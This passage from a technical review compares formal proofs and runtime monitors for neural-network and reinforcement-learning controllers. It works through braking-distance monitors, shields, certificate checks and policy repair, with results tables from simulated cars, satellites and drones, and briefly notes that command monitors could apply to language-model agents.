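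The last case is a policy that is too large for closed-loop verifiers and acts in a world that no available equations describe. An example is π0.5, a vision-language-action policy that learned from demonstrations. Size is only part of the difficulty. Murray notes that researchers have recently applied certificates of the kind he studies to models with billions of parameters. But such a certificate covers only small changes around one input. A closed-loop proof that π0.5 will fold a towel would need equations for how cloth moves and what the camera will then show, as well as a mathematical definition of "folded". Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes such policies useful also makes it harder to be confident in them. Monitors such as *VLA-FAIL* need neither equations nor examples of failure, so they can run on these policies today, although all those tested so far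 miss some failures or raise false alarms. Engineers can still prove narrower facts about the robot, such as that a speed limiter on the arm always works.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become an important part of language models' later training, so the same reasoning applies to them. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by writing text and running commands, is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. There are no equations for the other people's software, websites and people it deals with, and nobody can write "do not mislead the user" as a mathematical property. Engineers could prove that a separate program blocks every command to delete files outside one folder, but that proof would cover the program, not the model. A monitor can check each command before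 the computer runs it, and it usually has more time than a monitor on a moving car because the agent can wait. But some of the agent's actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone either.

### Three positions

Marzari and colleagues argue that proof is essential in safety-critical applications, mainly because testing alone can't rule out rare failures. The ACAS Xu results support them. A monitor doesn't remove the problem, since testing it also requires examples of those failures. The argument is strong where a single failure is intolerable and an adequate model exists, but it is weaker as a guide to what engineers can do now. All but one of the formal methods in the survey's own comparison table analyse single decisions rather than whole runs. The only method for transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language-action policies, is marked as not ready for reinforcement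 learning.

Zolfagharian and colleagues come closest to arguing that only monitoring scales. They say that there are too many possible situations to test, that formally verifying a policy is NP-complete and takes a lot of computation, and that conditions can change after deployment. A monitor like SMARLA can instead learn from test runs that developers have already collected.

Trained controllers are often much easier to verify than the worst case, so the NP-completeness of verification is a weaker argument against static proofs than it sounds. Monitors also scale poorly in one respect, because the rarer a failure is, the more runs it takes to collect examples. The claim that only monitoring scales is currently right for π0.5 but wrong for a small controller with a good physical model.

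Others regard static proofs and runtime monitors as complementary. Henzinger and colleagues describe their monitor as a complement to static verification because a proof made in advance may not cover an uncertain environment or an inaccurate model. Hodge and colleagues describe monitoring as the way operators find out whether design assumptions still hold.

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that grasps debris in space. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the debris in the right place, and checked the system with both static verification and runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical arm also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

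This third position fits the evidence best, but the monitor has to check something the proof assumes, using information that doesn't fail along with the controller's. On the racing car, the proofs assumed accurate LiDAR readings. A monitor that forecasts crashes from a position calculated with the same LiDAR could fail in the same corner as the controller. A monitor that compares the LiDAR readings with those of a second distance sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, would be more likely to detect that the LiDAR had missed a wall.

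## Formal verification carried out during operation

Deriving a monitor from a safety proof is the most direct way to make it check what the proof assumes. Engineers first prove that a controller is safe in a mathematical model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) then turns the model into a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step of a real run. As long as the formula holds, the proof applies to that run.

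### A braking example

Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ towards an obstacle at distance $d$. It chooses a new acceleration $a$ at least every $T$ seconds, and it can always brake at rate $b$. Stopping takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so the car has $d - v^2/(2b)$ metres to spare. Braking at rate $b$ leaves this margin unchanged, because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink together. Coasting or accelerating uses some of it up. The car may therefore coast or accelerate only if some margin will remain $T$ seconds later:

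$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} < d$$

If the car starts with a positive margin and brakes whenever braking is the only action that satisfies the formula, the margin stays positive after every step. The car therefore never reaches the obstacle, however long it drives. As with Simplex, this holds regardless of what the network outputs.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. The obstacle is 52 m away. If the network selects an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would need 54.35 m to speed up for half a second and then stop, so the monitor forbids it. Coasting for half a second and then braking would take 50 m, so the monitor allows coasting. Half a second later, the obstacle is 42 m away. Coasting again would still require 50 m, so the car has to brake, and it stops 2 m short of the obstacle.

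This formula is a *controller monitor*, because it checks the action the controller has chosen. ModelPlex can also produce a *model monitor*, which checks whether the last step went as the model predicts. After half a second of braking, the car should be travelling at 17.5 m/s. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², its speed is 18 m/s, and the monitor reports that the model is wrong.

The report is correct but comes too late. At 18 m/s the car now needs 40.5 m to stop but has only 32.5 m, so it will hit the obstacle at 8 m/s. A model monitor can only find a fault that has already affected the motion. If the car had braked briefly a kilometre earlier, the same monitor would have found the worn brakes in time.

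A real car never matches an exact prediction, so engineers usually write the model with ranges of values. If the model allows for worn brakes, worn brakes no longer trigger an alarm, but the car has to keep a longer distance at all times.

### Justified Speculative Control

A reinforcement learning agent can use both monitors while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes one way to do this, called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the agent compares the last transition with the model. If the transition fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action, because the restrictions came from a model that has just proved wrong.

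Fulton and Platzer prove that such an agent never breaks the safety property, even during training, as long as the model is accurate and the agent observes the whole state. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control task, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. The agent stored its Q-values in a table rather than in a neural network. The table below shows the outcomes from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps. In the "with jolts" rows, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model didn't allow for.

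| Training method | Crashes | Loses the other car | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, with jolts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| Justified Speculative Control, with jolts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The monitors prevented crashes, as the theorem guarantees, but from 96 per cent of the starting states the agent braked so much that it lost the other car. The ordinary agent performed so poorly that the comparison provides little evidence of how much a monitor would improve a competent policy.

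Letting the agent take any action after a mismatch is also hard to defend outside a simulator. When the worn brakes in the example trigger the model monitor, braking is still the car's best action, but an unrestricted agent might accelerate. Fulton and Platzer tested one improvement that rewards the agent for returning to states the model describes. When jolts occurred with a probability of 50 per cent, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34.

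### A neural car controller

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applies the same approach to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in a highway simulator. The networks choose whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. The formula resembles the one above, but it compares the stopping points of two cars, as in the earlier calculation of a safe gap. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main proof for a car driving behind another, and the proven result holds for any length of driving time.

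The researchers first used the formula to verify a network before deployment. A verifier searched for inputs on which the network chooses a forbidden action and found 14,917 regions of them in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Braking would have prevented all 538. Cars rarely braked hard during the network's training, so training did little to teach it how to respond.

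They then used the formula during operation in two ways. One version replaces any forbidden action with braking, following the design of VeriPhy, a tool that generates a controller's program and monitors from a proof. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) also verified the translation into an executable program, so that safety depends on whether the physical world behaves like the model, and tried the result on robot hardware. The highway study used a plain Python version without these guarantees. The other version, a shield based on Justified Speculative Control, picks the permitted action that the network rates highest.

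In 1,000 simulated runs behind a hard-braking car, all starting with enough room to stop, the network alone crashed 996 times. With either the shield or the version that could only substitute braking, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The following car kept its speed in 6.3 per cent of steps with the shield, but in none with the other version.

The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of forbidden choices, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. Neither network has therefore been proven safe on its own, and the safe runs came from giving a small verified rule control over an unverified network.

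The rule also exposed problems in the simulator. In its default configuration, an action labelled "brake" could make the car speed up. The action lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. The researchers switched to direct control of acceleration before training their networks. Later, there were 221 simulated crashes in which the car had made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator was calculating motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

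The mismatch was more serious for the model monitor, because the simulator departed from the proof's model so often that the full check would have disabled the shield in most states. The researchers therefore reduced it to checking whether the car could still stop safely. This kept the shield working, but the reduced check can't detect worn brakes until the car has lost its safety margin.

### Verifying a certificate a few seconds ahead

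ModelPlex requires a proof before deployment. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for cases where that proof is missing because a neural network trained as a barrier certificate would take too long to verify over the whole state space. The monitor checks the certificate only in the states the system could reach next, which takes far fewer checks, as their grid comparison showed.

At every step, the monitor computes a set containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It uses a model of the physics and known limits on the control inputs, such as the maximum thrust, so it needs no access to the policy. If the set contains no unsafe state, the check ends for that step. If it does, the certificate's boundary must lie between the current state and the unsafe one, and the monitor finds a point on it by repeatedly halving the distance.

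The monitor then checks the barrier conditions around that point. The certificates are ReLU networks, which are linear within any region where no neuron switches on or off, so checking the conditions there only requires solving a set of linear inequalities. The monitor repeats this in neighbouring regions, where a single neuron has switched, until it has covered the part of the boundary within reach. If a condition fails anywhere, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback can take over.

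How far ahead it must look depends on three times. Suppose the fallback needs $h = 2$ seconds to bring the system to safety, observations arrive every $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds, and each check takes slightly less than that. A check that starts at 10.0 seconds finishes just before 10.1. The next one starts at 10.1 and may not finish until 10.2, so the first result has to serve until then. Just before 10.2 seconds, the system still needs a guarantee for the following 2 seconds, which means until 12.2. The check that started at 10.0 therefore has to cover 2.2 seconds, or in general

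$$h + 2\varepsilon$$

With a lookahead of only $h + \varepsilon$, the guarantee would end at 12.1 seconds. If the second check failed at 10.2 seconds, the fallback would have 1.9 seconds left. The system must also complete one check before it starts, because no earlier result covers the first interval. If checks take longer than $\varepsilon$, several can run in parallel, each with a correspondingly longer lookahead.

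### The satellite experiment

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that must stay within another satellite's line of sight while approaching it. They don't say how they trained the satellite's controller. They compared four certificates of different sizes, each in 323 runs from random starting states. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a lookahead of 200 steps covers 20 seconds. The table shows how many runs triggered a warning at each lookahead. "8 × 16" means eight hidden layers of 16 neurons.

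| Certificate | Full verification beforehand | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | 160 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | disproved in 6 s | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

The monitor was fast enough in every case, taking less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. The warning counts for the 8 × 16 certificate are less certain. At 200 steps, the runs with and without a warning add up to only 306. The numbers of runs without a warning are also identical to those for the 16 × 16 certificate at every lookahead, which suggests a copying error.

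Henzinger and colleagues count certificate violations but don't report how many of the 164 runs with warnings would have ended in harm. The number could be small, because a warning means that the certificate violates one of its conditions somewhere the satellite could reach, which may be far from its actual path. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 m/s could reach any parked car along the next 400 metres of road within 20 seconds, even if its driver is steering well clear of them all. The controller may also be sound even if the certificate is faulty.

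The increase from 5 warnings to 164 supports the same conclusion. A longer lookahead enlarges the set of states to check, which raises the chance of finding a flaw in the certificate without making the satellite's flight any more dangerous. To find out how useful the warnings are, the researchers could let the warned runs continue without intervention and count how many left the line of sight. If five of the 164 did, 97 per cent of the warnings at 200 steps would have been unnecessary.

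An operator should therefore make the lookahead only as long as the fallback needs to reach safety. If the satellite can reach safety within four seconds, a lookahead of about 40 steps is enough and would have interrupted only five of the 323 runs.

Full verification disproved the largest certificate in six seconds, before any flight, whereas the monitor found that certificate's flaws only in some runs. The two-hour failure occurred with one verifier, SEEV, and faster ones may follow. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports that the slowest part of an earlier method is listing every combination of linear regions that meet at the boundary, and it proposes a different condition to check.

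### Shielding only where the proof fails

An ordinary shield checks every action, even in states where the policy always acts safely. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses verification before deployment to find those states, so that the shield can stay off in them. The method first divides the input space into regions and samples each one for unsafe decisions. A formal verifier then checks every region that looked safe, and any region with a counterexample moves to the unsafe group. Only the regions that pass this check have a proof of safety.

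The set of unsafe regions can be very large. On Particle World, a simple navigation task, each policy had about 60,000 on average, and searching them all at every step would cancel much of the saving in computation. The researchers therefore merged neighbouring regions into larger ones. The merged regions include some safe states, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but it still runs whenever it is needed.

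They tested the method on five PPO-trained policies for each of two navigation tasks. "Computing time" in the table is relative to the same policy without a shield.

| Task | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, guided shield | Share of steps with the guided shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% |

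On Particle World, the full shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the policies' actions, so most of its computation had no effect. The guided shield cut computing time by 41 to 65 per cent. Much larger savings were unlikely with these regions, because identifying the system's current region also takes time. On Mapless Navigation, one policy still took 1.5 times as long, although the shield was on for only 3 per cent of steps.

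The savings on Mapless Navigation were as high as 71 per cent, but the researchers skipped formal verification there to save time and relied on sampling, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. On Particle World, formal verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster, a modest amount of time unless the policy is retrained often.

### Using violations to repair a policy

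The methods described so far leave the policy unchanged. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses monitors to collect new training data. The method needs a way to run the system, but not equations for its dynamics. It begins with a policy and a barrier certificate trained together by SABLAS, an existing method that penalises violations of the barrier conditions instead of maximising a reward.

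The first monitor, CertPM, checks the barrier conditions at each observed state. For a system that moves continuously, the third condition limits how fast $B$ may rise as the state approaches the boundary at $B = 0$. In this version, the rate of increase may not exceed $-B$. If $B$ rises from −0.50 to −0.44 in a tenth of a second, its rate of 0.6 per second exceeds the limit of 0.5, so CertPM flags the state even though the system is still inside the certified region.

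The second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, leave the certified region or break the third condition if it accelerated in the worst possible way. For example, a drone that is 6 m from another, approaches it at 2 m/s and can accelerate at 4 m/s² could hit it in 1.3 seconds. PredPM raises a warning if any of these times is below its threshold. The paper prints this rule with the inequality reversed, but higher thresholds produced more warnings in the tests, which fits the description given here.

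The repair procedure runs the policy from many starting states and collects every state that triggers a warning. It then trains the policy and the certificate further on these states, or only the certificate if the policy is already good enough. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. They compared it with a simple monitor that flags a state only once the drone is too close to another drone. The table shows averages over 50 new runs.

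| Source of new training data | States flagged | Time in safe states | Time the third condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 45.4% |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 90.7% |
| PredPM, fewest warnings | 146 | 99.06% | 90.1% |
| PredPM, more warnings | 355 | 98.67% | 90.1% |
| PredPM, most warnings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.7% |

The certificate made the new data more useful. With 146 flagged states, PredPM improved the policy more than the simple monitor did with 878. A likely reason is that the simple monitor collects states in which the mistake has already happened, while PredPM and CertPM also collect states that lead up to it. The small differences between CertPM and the PredPM settings could easily be due to chance.

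The repaired drone is still far from safe, as it spends 0.87 per cent of the time too close to another drone, or about one second in a two-minute run. The certificate can't serve as a proof because its third condition still fails about 9 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining carries no guarantee and could make a policy worse, although this didn't happen in their tests. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

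PredPM could also give warnings during operation. In the runs that Yu and colleagues plotted, it predicted that the system would leave the certified region earlier than it predicted a safety violation. Those few runs aren't enough to establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

### What these methods still need

Verification during operation needs less work in advance than a full proof, but it needs much of the same information. The table lists what each method requires, including a method that estimates the state.

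| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Knowledge of the state | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex monitor | Equations, with ranges for values such as braking rate | Every measured quantity in the formula | Fallback action |
| Certificate monitor | Equations and limits on control inputs | All variables | Fallback controller |
| Verification-guided shielding | Enough to compute a shield | All variables | Safe replacement action |
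| CertPM | None | All variables | More training |
| PredPM | A limit on acceleration | All variables | More training |
| Interval observer | Equations and limits on inputs | Exact measurements of some variables | None of its own |

An *interval observer* helps when sensors measure only part of the state. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) presents one for systems with neural network controllers. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every state variable, updates both using the system's equations, and corrects them with each new measurement. It also runs two modified copies of the network, which compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's output using the same interval arithmetic as the simplest verifiers.

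Xiang tested the observer on a simulated cruise control system. The car's sensors measured its own speed and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, but not either car's acceleration. Xiang assumed only that the acceleration commanded in the car ahead lay between −3 and 2 m/s². The observer's bounds contained the true values throughout the 100-second simulation. When the network uses only measured quantities, as it did here, its size hardly affects the design of the observer, so the method could work with large networks.

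The bounds describe the present state, so a monitor that predicts danger would need to combine them with a forecast. They also depend on exact measurements. If a LiDAR misses a wall, as it did on the small racing car, the observer corrects its bounds towards a false reading, and the true distance may fall outside them.

The methods that intervene also need a fallback that works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can do less than the learned controller, but it has to be simple enough to verify. As with Astrobee, the fallback may also depend on the part that has just failed. In the braking example, the model monitor detects that the brakes are weak, but the fallback uses those same brakes, so the warning would be much more useful in a car with a second, independent set.
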